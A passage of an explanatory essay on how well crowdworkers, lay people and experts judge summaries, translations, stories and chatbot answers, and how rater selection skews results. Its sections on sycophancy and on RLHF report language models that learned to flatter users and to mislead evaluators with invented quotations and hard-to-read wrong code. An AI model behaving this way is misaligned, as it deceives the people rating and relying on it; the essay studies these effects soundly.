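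The articles explain only a small part of the workers' agreement. A reliability of 0.83 means that another five workers would reproduce about 83% of the variation in the averages. At most 16% of the variation is associated with the article and about 1% with the system, so roughly two-thirds reflects agreement about particular summaries. Neither length nor anything the experts valued explains this agreement. Length had a correlation below 0.09 with the crowd's scores on every quality.

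One possible cause is a clerical error. If somebody had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the same article, the workers would still agree with one another and scores would still vary by article, but the differences between systems and nearly all of the agreement with experts would disappear. This is conjecture, and Narayanan leaves the cause open. Asking new workers to score a few dozen of the summaries would be a cheap way to test it.

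### Unrelated or opposed?

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the same ratings in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They mainly studied what goes on inside two LLM judges, but they also compared the human panels by calculating Krippendorff's alpha between the panels' median scores. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency.

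The negative alpha values probably arise because the two panels used different parts of the scale, not because the crowd liked what the experts disliked. The experts' median score for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, whereas the crowd's most common score was 4 on every quality. Alpha counts such a shift as disagreement, but correlation ignores it. Narayanan's correlations for consistency and fluency were 0.01 and 0.05, so the two panels' ratings of those qualities were almost unrelated.

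The choice between alpha and correlation also affects a second finding. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that workers formed one overall impression of a summary and gave it similar marks for every quality. Haldar and colleagues checked this by calculating alpha between a panel's scores for different qualities. The average was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts, and they concluded that the crowd's four scores measured nearly the same thing. But the experts gave nearly all summaries top marks for consistency and fluency and lower marks for coherence and relevance, which would lower alpha even if the four scores rose and fell together. The gap is much smaller with correlation, the measure Narayanan used, at 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts.

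The mismatch could not have arisen because the workers were scoring general quality. Their scores should then have followed the experts' overall scores, but the correlation between the two was 0.07.

Experts also disagree with each other. Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the middle score of the other two and got an average alpha of 0.75 for consistency but only 0.42 for relevance. The relevance figure is still far above the crowd's 0.06, but it means a single expert's relevance rating is a fairly personal opinion.

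All 16 systems date from 2017 to 2019, and Haldar and colleagues point out that the systems' summaries contain more surface errors than current models would make, which limits how far the result applies to today's outputs. The result is still strange, because an untrained reader should notice a repeated word more easily than a subtle distortion in polished prose.

### Is it a difference in skill?

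SummEval cannot settle whether experts are better raters, because only the experts had a second round of rating. Narayanan warns against treating her result as evidence that crowdwork is poor. She says it shows that the panels are not interchangeable, but not that either is right. The second round probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two groups, because the experts revisited only their largest disagreements, and that seems unlikely to have turned a substantial correlation with the crowd into none.

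Questions with known answers are a better way to compare skill. *LongEval* (2023) altered summaries to introduce errors and asked people whether each one contained a mistake. Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters badge and approval rates of at least 90% were right 62% of the time, when guessing would get about half. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The freelancers also agreed with one another far more, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.15 for the Mechanical Turk workers.

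This was a preliminary trial, but it measured correctness, and a second round or differences in taste are unlikely to explain its result. The workers had already passed Amazon's filters when they took this test as a qualification task, and they did badly. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a badge and an approval rate do not identify people who can find errors in a summary. Its implications for crowdworkers in general are less clear, because the few who would have passed might have done as well as the freelancers.

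SummEval's crowd likewise passed only platform filters. Later projects have often required more. *UniSumEval* admitted only workers with a perfect score on a test modelled on the task, spent over $30,000 on ratings of 2,025 summaries, and paid a $25 bonus for every 500 good ratings in a row. SummEval's result may not hold for a tested crowd, although the workers selected by Zhang and colleagues showed that a test does not guarantee a match with experts.

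Readers of a published study often can't tell what kind of crowd it used. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most recent collections of human ratings of summaries rely on crowds, and in one count only 7 of 71 papers with such ratings described any quality control.

### Translation: where the human came last

Machine translation researchers had found the same problem five years before Narayanan's study. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition. The ratings covered 2,000 segments (mostly single sentences) of Chinese news translated into English and 1,418 segments of English news translated into German. For each language pair, the researchers compared ten sets of translations, some by people.

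This is how four panels placed one of the human translations from Chinese:

| Panel | Task | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's crowd, 115 people | Score from 0 to 100 against a reference translation | 9th of 9 |
| A second crowd, 70 people | Score from 0 to 6 | 7th of 10 |
| Six professional translators | Score from 0 to 6 | 2nd of 10 |
| Six other professional translators | Mark each error and how serious it is | 2nd of 10 |

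Both groups of professionals ranked the other human translation first. The competition's crowd had ranked one translation below all the machine translations, although professionals preferred it to every one of them.

The competition's crowd also compared each translation with another English version, while the professionals compared it with the Chinese original. The second crowd and the first group of professionals are easier to compare because they used the same scale and layout. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave one, which makes the crowd's averages noisier. Still, on the scale from 0 to 6, the crowd's averages for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, with no gap between the human and machine translations. The professionals rated the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine translation 4.03.

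The crowd agreed with the professionals much more closely on the German translations. On the same scale, crowdworkers put two human translations first and second, as the professionals did. Across all ten translations, the published ranks from the crowd and from the professionals who marked errors have a Spearman correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.32 for Chinese. The German translations also varied more in quality, with professionals' averages ranging from 3.32 to 5.16, against 3.89 to 4.34 for the Chinese ones. With only ten translations in each list, this is only suggestive, but it fits Freitag and colleagues' view that crowd scores are informative when translations are poor and are obscured by noise as translations improve.

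*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) noted that some claims that machines translate as well as people relied on ratings from bilingual crowdworkers, and that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers had tested them on output from older, weaker systems.

Like Haq and colleagues, Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations. Their evidence is a third human translation into German, whose translators had paraphrased as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it third, and the competition's raters for German ranked it last. But those raters were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers, and the crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Crowdworkers may favour literal translations, but people with more training seem to favour them too.

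### Stories: side by side or one at a time

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) compared Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of stories with English teachers' ratings. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write another story for each prompt. Stories were at most 150 words long. Three people scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was.

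GPT-2's stories often wandered away from the prompt within a few sentences, so raters who read carefully should have scored them lower. The workers, who had approval rates above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an address in an English-speaking country, hardly did:

| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
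| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Three English teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The top row shows ranges because the researchers ran the same task with the human stories on three days. GPT-2 could look worse than the human writers or about equal to them, depending on which day's ratings the researchers used for the comparison. On the second day, workers gave the human stories slightly lower marks for grammar than other workers gave GPT-2's stories.

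Some workers rated stories too quickly to have read them. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds per story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. Raising the worker requirements to 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, even stricter than SummEval's, only reduced that share to 35%.

Similar workers did much better when they saw the two stories together, so carelessness was only part of the problem. The gap in relevance widened to 0.79 points, nearly two-thirds of the teachers' gap. The teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two. A worker who sees a single odd story can't know what a 3 should look like. The teachers had rated all the human stories a week before GPT-2's, so they already had a standard when they rated the machine's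 work. Some of their apparent expertise was therefore practice, which a client could give to anyone.

The teachers did not agree with one another especially well. Their alpha for the coherence of the human stories was 0.14, the same as the workers' on the day they agreed most. The teachers' average ratings still distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, because individual quirks tend to cancel out over 200 stories if each rater is judging the right thing. Low agreement is a bigger problem when a client needs to know whether one particular story is good.

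Karpinska and colleagues recruited the teachers through people they knew, but three certified teachers from Upwork gave similar results. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers.

### Current models and current platforms

There is less evidence on current AI systems. The closest study is *HumanAgencyBench*. Its researchers tended to side with the LLM judge over the Prolific crowd, but no expert panel rated the same responses. The researchers suggested that the workers knew too little about the subjects or spent too little time on them. The study had attention checks and asked workers to explain the problems they found, so the workers were probably not clicking at random.

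Other recent comparisons include experts, but on related tasks. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models scored the empathy of messages on 21 points, such as those a trainer might use to assess a counsellor. The researchers measured agreement between the crowd and the experts with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across the points, with a median of 0.33. The crowd's average scores were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 points. The researchers suspect that workers without training in the scoring frameworks gave credit for good intentions, while the experts judged what the message expressed.

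A range that wide suggests it makes little sense to ask whether crowds match experts in general. An earlier survey, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), supports a similar view of machine-written text. It cites work that found crowdworkers suitable for judging several qualities of a text, as long as researchers interpreted the results carefully. But the crowdworkers had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repetitive.

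Difficult texts do not seem to be the main reason for the gap between crowd and expert ratings. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers, other human coders and language models sorted texts into categories. The crowdworkers were evidently reading the texts, because they disagreed more on those that also divided the language models or the coders. The language models agreed with the coders less on tasks where the coders often disagreed with one another. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the language models did, and less than the coders agreed with one another. Their agreement with the coders stayed low even on tasks where the coders usually agreed.

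## Can ordinary raters see errors in answers that read well?

SummEval's crowdworkers gave middling scores to a summary in which an incident "was caught on a manhole cover", a mistake that anyone can spot without outside knowledge. Chatbots now write much more fluently, and many of their remaining errors look just like correct statements. For example, an answer about farming might claim that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state. A rater who knows that California grows the most will mark it wrong, but one who doesn't can either take the time to look it up or go by how the answer sounds.

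A language model can write with detail and confidence whether or not its facts are right. Judging by these qualities is more reasonable with human writers, since people who know a subject usually write about it in more detail and with more confidence. If raters reward detail and confidence in a model's answers, the reward model learns to score them highly, and the chatbot learns to supply them. Researchers have tested several of these steps, mostly on models that are now old.

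### Confident and lengthy answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions in different tones. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and unsure, or authoritative and very knowledgeable. Prolific workers with a 100% approval rating then marked the errors in each answer. The authors checked about 60 answers in each tone themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused to help:

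| Tone | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The differences between the authors' own figures are unreliable, because 20.3% and 24.6% are only about two answers apart in such a small sample, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The authors also knew what they expected to find. But bias or luck would have to be extreme to explain why they found eleven times as many errors as the crowd in the assertive answers.

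In a companion experiment, the workers gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. They also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although the facts in them had not changed, so a bad overall impression seems to have influenced the fact check.

Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay left little time for it. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for several kinds of error, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker finished both answers in under three minutes.

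Answers that seemed more assertive also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters preferred longer answers too, until the answers became repetitive.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations also made people more confident that a model's answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation included "I am not sure", but such wording helps only if it appears when the answer is likely to be wrong.

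A more recent experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanation of its earlier answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. Predicting a model's answers is a different task from checking facts, but here too the explanation raised confidence far more than accuracy.

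### Answers that agree with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one. For each misconception, a language model wrote one answer that agreed with the user and another that corrected the user and explained why. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two answers without internet access.

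The workers usually preferred the correct answer, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This is a fairly good result for people who could not look anything up and faced an answer selected to persuade them. However, they had an advantage over real users because the mistaken belief was not their own. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers diet programme "is sensible and long-standing". A worker who preferred the answer that agreed with it was not clearly wrong.

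The reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2 did worse in some comparisons, scoring the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. These percentages describe the reward model's scores, not people's choices, and Anthropic had trained the model on a mixture of human and AI judgements.

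Sharma and colleagues also used such a model, Claude 2's reward model, to choose the best of 4,096 answers to each misconception. A language model had written the answers with instructions to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

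An analysis of 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined this question using three large collections of human choices, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that human ratings generally teach chatbots to flatter, though they may still do so for particular topics or under particular rating instructions.

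People are probably more easily misled by an answer that reads well when they asked the question themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher for quality and were more willing to use the model again. A crowdworker reading someone else's conversation has less reason to favour a flattering answer.

### What happens when a model trains on the ratings

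Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the whole process, from training a model on ratings to having people evaluate its output. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems.

The evaluators were better qualified than a typical crowd. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. They trained the evaluators, checked their error rates and paid more for correct judgements. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and did not know whether the output came from the model before or after its training.

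For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. They used this in place of human judgement because evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

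| Reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Answers: judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, although the outputs were barely more correct. In the second row, evaluators judging the trained model's outputs did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change comes from more convincing wrong answers, not harder questions.

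Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort does not explain the result. Training had changed the outputs. Before training, the model sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and included believable fabrications. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of them. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

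When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself. But people had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which nobody can read carefully in that time. The experiment does not show how the same people would have done with half an hour, or how large the effect is in current models, which are far more capable and whose developers use other training signals besides human ratings.

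### Medicine, law and programming

The obvious remedy in specialist fields is to hire raters who know the subject. Few studies have compared lay people's and professionals' judgements of the same AI answers, and those few are small or use old models.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed about 100 members of the public answers to medical questions without naming the source. Some answers came from doctors on an online health forum and others from GPT-3. Participants judged 95% of GPT-3's accurate answers to be valid, compared with 87% of its inaccurate answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also found the doctors' answers, which were often terse and clumsily worded, harder to understand.

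The way the researchers classified answers as inaccurate weakens the comparison. Four physicians marked each GPT-3 answer as accurate, "maybe" accurate or not accurate. Three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so that group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. Physicians who knew which answers came from the AI also rated them significantly lower than the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know found no significant difference. The lay readers probably missed real errors, but some of the physicians may have marked answers down because a machine wrote them.

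Newer chatbots may make fewer serious errors for lay people to miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The lay raters judged all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. The physicians flagged hallucinations, meaning invented facts, in fewer than 1% of cases, so the favourable lay ratings don't necessarily show uncritical reading. Lay raters found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, and they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. With so few raters, either pattern could be chance.

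A missing warning is harder for a lay reader to notice than a false claim. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), in which 15 physicians assessed four chatbots, gives the example of a parent who asks how to manage a child's fever. The chatbot's answer may be well written and accurate but fail to mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A lay rater could check each claim and still approve the answer.

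*Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. They may have mistaken complex language for quality. The researchers also note that lawyers tend to give both sides of an argument and avoid certainty, which may be good practice but sounds less helpful. The result does not show that the lay people chose badly, since willingness to follow advice does not measure whether the advice is right.

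Replacing the lay rater with a language model does not necessarily help. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared how an examining committee and GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. The two gave similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o gave much higher marks for the legal reasoning and missed many of the weaknesses the committee listed, even though it had the correct legal analysis.

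Professionals can also miss errors in their own field. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets some condition. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and decided whether each assertion was correct.

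The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The most extreme example involved a function that lists the items two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. Programmers who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the error took 123.

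Explanations in plain English did not help. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion did, programmers were less accurate than when the explanation was exact, and more confident than when they had no explanation. Accuracy did not detectably depend on programming experience, skill in Python or use of language models.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small study, reports a more favourable result for expertise. Expert programmers could often recognise and ignore a chatbot's made-up debugging advice, while novices were at serious risk of being misled. Experts may find it easier to recognise advice that leads nowhere than a single wrong condition in an otherwise sensible line of code.

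Lay raters do better when published evidence is available. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a long series of experiments on misinformation in which crowdworkers who searched for evidence often agreed with professional fact-checkers about public statements. A rater can look up a politician's claim about unemployment, but one who does not know that an answer about fever should mention young babies has no reason to check whether it does.

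Evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, a language model's explanations, or both. Their average confidence in the judgements they got wrong was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without help were less confident because they knew they were mostly guessing.

### What kind of experience helps?

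Two studies of a simpler task, telling machine-written text from human writing, suggest that experience can matter a great deal. For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited 780 Mechanical Turk workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and approval rates above 95%. Each read five stories, news articles or recipes, most little more than 100 words long. Workers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written the text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2. When it was GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

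The workers' explanations help show why. In a sample of 150, workers commented on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on what the text meant. One worker wrote that AI "has terrible grammer". Someone who expects a machine to make spelling mistakes will take fluent text for human writing.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers. Some read advice about what to look for, some practised on three individual texts and saw the answers, and others practised by comparing pairs of texts. Practice on individual texts worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. It also made workers think more about content, but three examples were evidently too few to make them good at the task.

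Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who were very good at detecting machine-written text, and did so without training anyone. They first hired five freelancers to read 60 articles. Four of them did not use language models for writing and performed at about chance level. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. They then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all four did well.

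| Group | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly called machine-written | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who did not write with language models | 57% | 52% | 4.03 |
| Five frequent users | 93% | about 3% | 4.39 |

The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about whether a machine had written the article in only one of 300 cases, over five rounds that included different models and attempts to disguise the machine-written text. These users noticed formulaic structures and words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The less experienced readers often took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign that a machine had written the article.

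Russell and colleagues' readers had longer texts and better pay than Clark and colleagues' workers, and had to write a paragraph about each decision. But the four less experienced readers had the same advantages and still did no better than chance. The researchers also chose the last four frequent users for their background rather than their test scores, so they are less likely to have picked out a few talented people. With only nine readers, it is unclear whether using language models made the difference or whether people who write and edit for a living are better at noticing style.

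The skill did not always carry over to new models. One of the five frequent users caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those o1-pro wrote when the researchers told it to write more like a person. This reader relied too much on informal language as a sign of human writing. The other four made up for these misses, but a client who hired only this reader would have had a much worse result.

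Being able to recognise a model's style also doesn't mean that a rater can find its mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that people who used language models more were better at judging assertions, and the evaluators misled by Wen and colleagues' models included many writers and teachers. To find errors, a rater therefore probably needs practice with that particular kind of error, as well as knowledge of the subject.

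### Experts disagree too

Even a verified expert, such as a doctor whose licence a platform has checked, cannot supply a single correct answer when the question is partly a matter of judgement. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied how nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts rated qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

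About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Lin and colleagues do not state how many scores they compared, but the number may be very small, since all three percentages are exact eighths. A one-point change is also a mild disagreement. Still, the changes give some reason to doubt that an expert's first score is the correct one.

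The evidence that the experts differed from one another is indirect, because Lin and colleagues did not publish a measure of agreement between them. They did ask a language model to predict each expert's scores. Given no examples, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The experts had scored different sets of proposals, which may explain part of the gap, but a difference this large suggests that they also applied different standards.

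The experts could not easily put those standards into words. When the researchers gave the model each expert's description of how they scored, its predictions got worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote the descriptions after scoring the proposals and may have been rationalising. The model may also have been bad at using the descriptions. But if the descriptions do not capture how the experts score, a client cannot expect other raters to reproduce an expert's judgements just by following that expert's written instructions.

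How much this matters depends on what the client is asking. One expert's answer can safely serve as a gold item when competent experts should agree, as doctors should that a feverish newborn needs urgent care, but not when the question is how innovative a business idea is.

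## When is an ordinary rater a better judge than an expert?

A pharmacist can judge better than most people whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. But patients know best whether they can follow the chatbot's instructions, and a pharmacist may judge this badly because she no longer notices which words are technical.

Ordinary raters are also better judges of what people want from an answer and what they find offensive. An expert can try to predict the public's reaction, but is wrong if the public reacts differently. Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, had to separate checkable claims from opinions when it began checking facts as well as collecting votes. It counts a claim about the US president's age as checkable, but not a claim that the president is doing a good job.

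Many rating tasks mix the two kinds of question. Someone who picks the better of two answers about a medicine may be weighing the dose, tone and length together, but an expert has special authority only on the dose.

### How a test can remove an opinion

Suppose 40% of a population finds a certain kind of joke offensive, and a client wants to measure how common that reaction is. If the client's answer key marks these jokes as inoffensive and the qualification study rejects everyone who disagrees, nobody left on the panel will object to the jokes, and the client will conclude that 0% of the population finds them offensive.

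A more forgiving test has a similar effect, but it is harder to notice. Say the test has ten items and a pass mark of eight. Two items are jokes of this kind, and every candidate has a 90% chance of getting each of the other eight right. Candidates who find the jokes offensive lose two points by answering honestly, so they must get all the other items right:

0.9^8 = 0.43

The other candidates can afford two mistakes:

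0.9^8 + 8 × 0.9^7 × 0.1 + 28 × 0.9^6 × 0.1^2 = 0.96

The share of the panel that finds the jokes offensive is then:

(0.4 × 0.43) / (0.4 × 0.43 + 0.6 × 0.96) = 0.23

| | No test | Pass mark of 8 out of 10 | Everyone who disagrees fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who find the jokes offensive | 40% | 23% | 0% |
| Chance that two raters agree about a joke | 52% | 65% | 100% |

Agreement rises as the estimate gets worse, so a client who looked only at agreement would think the test had worked. The client can't fix this by correcting the answer key, because these questions have no right answer. OpenAI ran this risk in 2022, when its researchers compared the texts that candidates flagged as sensitive with those they had flagged themselves.

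### How much do groups of raters differ?

If opinions vary between groups, a test that removes people who hold a particular opinion will remove more people from some groups than from others. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied such differences in judgements of safety. They had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. The raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a yes to any question counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with three to five in most projects of this kind.

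Google's trust-and-safety experts also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts alone considered 30% of all conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone considered 4% unsafe.

The crowd was more lenient than the experts, but majority voting exaggerates the difference. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the majority verdict is still "safe". About a third of individual ratings were "unsafe". It is also unclear who was right, because the overall verdict combines different kinds of question. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they should know best whether a reply breaks company policy, but they have no special authority on whether it offends people.

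Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. Latine raters agreed significantly more than other groups on one measure of reliability, while white raters agreed significantly more when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Each racial or ethnic group had only 13 to 25 people, so a few raters could have caused these differences.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 Prolific participants born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants chose their own topics, many of them moral or controversial, and rated answers from 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on what made an answer good.

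Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. Meta's Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These are among the largest shifts, and region may not explain all of them. Rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied a lot, and some models did much better on controversial topics than on everyday ones. But people who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

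Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. A choice by 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole better than a choice by 100 representative Americans, but it suited non-white people less, which average satisfaction alone would not show. No choice could please everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer beside answers from three other models chosen at random, they preferred it only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

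Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe the largest of these studies, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to participants by demographic group, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it matters who the raters are. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending both the same messages, and then compared the models on four qualities and overall.

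| Groups compared by | Average difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, another Mistral model, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

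Some of these shifts must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The small differences for ethnicity and politics may therefore mean little. Chance should affect all three comparisons about equally, so the larger figure for age is better evidence of a real difference. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), a study by researchers outside Prolific, also reports that groups of Arena voters differed substantially in which of two models they preferred.

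People can be the authority on what offends them, but only if researchers show them something that might. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which model was better overall. They suggest that ordinary conversations rarely raise these topics.

Balanced recruitment does not capture every difference in taste. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used about 128,000 Arena votes to estimate how much individual voters' tastes vary. They calculated that 53% of users would be better served by a model other than the one that best suits the average user. The average user slightly prefers answers with a table, but an estimated 42% prefer answers without one. The method may overstate these differences, because it cannot fully separate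 differences between people from changes in one person's tastes.

### Do public votes on chatbots match expert judgements?

Arena's voters take no qualification test. They ask their own questions and cannot see which models are answering. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the votes by having experts judge 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models. The experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison.

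| Models | Raters | Agreed | Expected from overall preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
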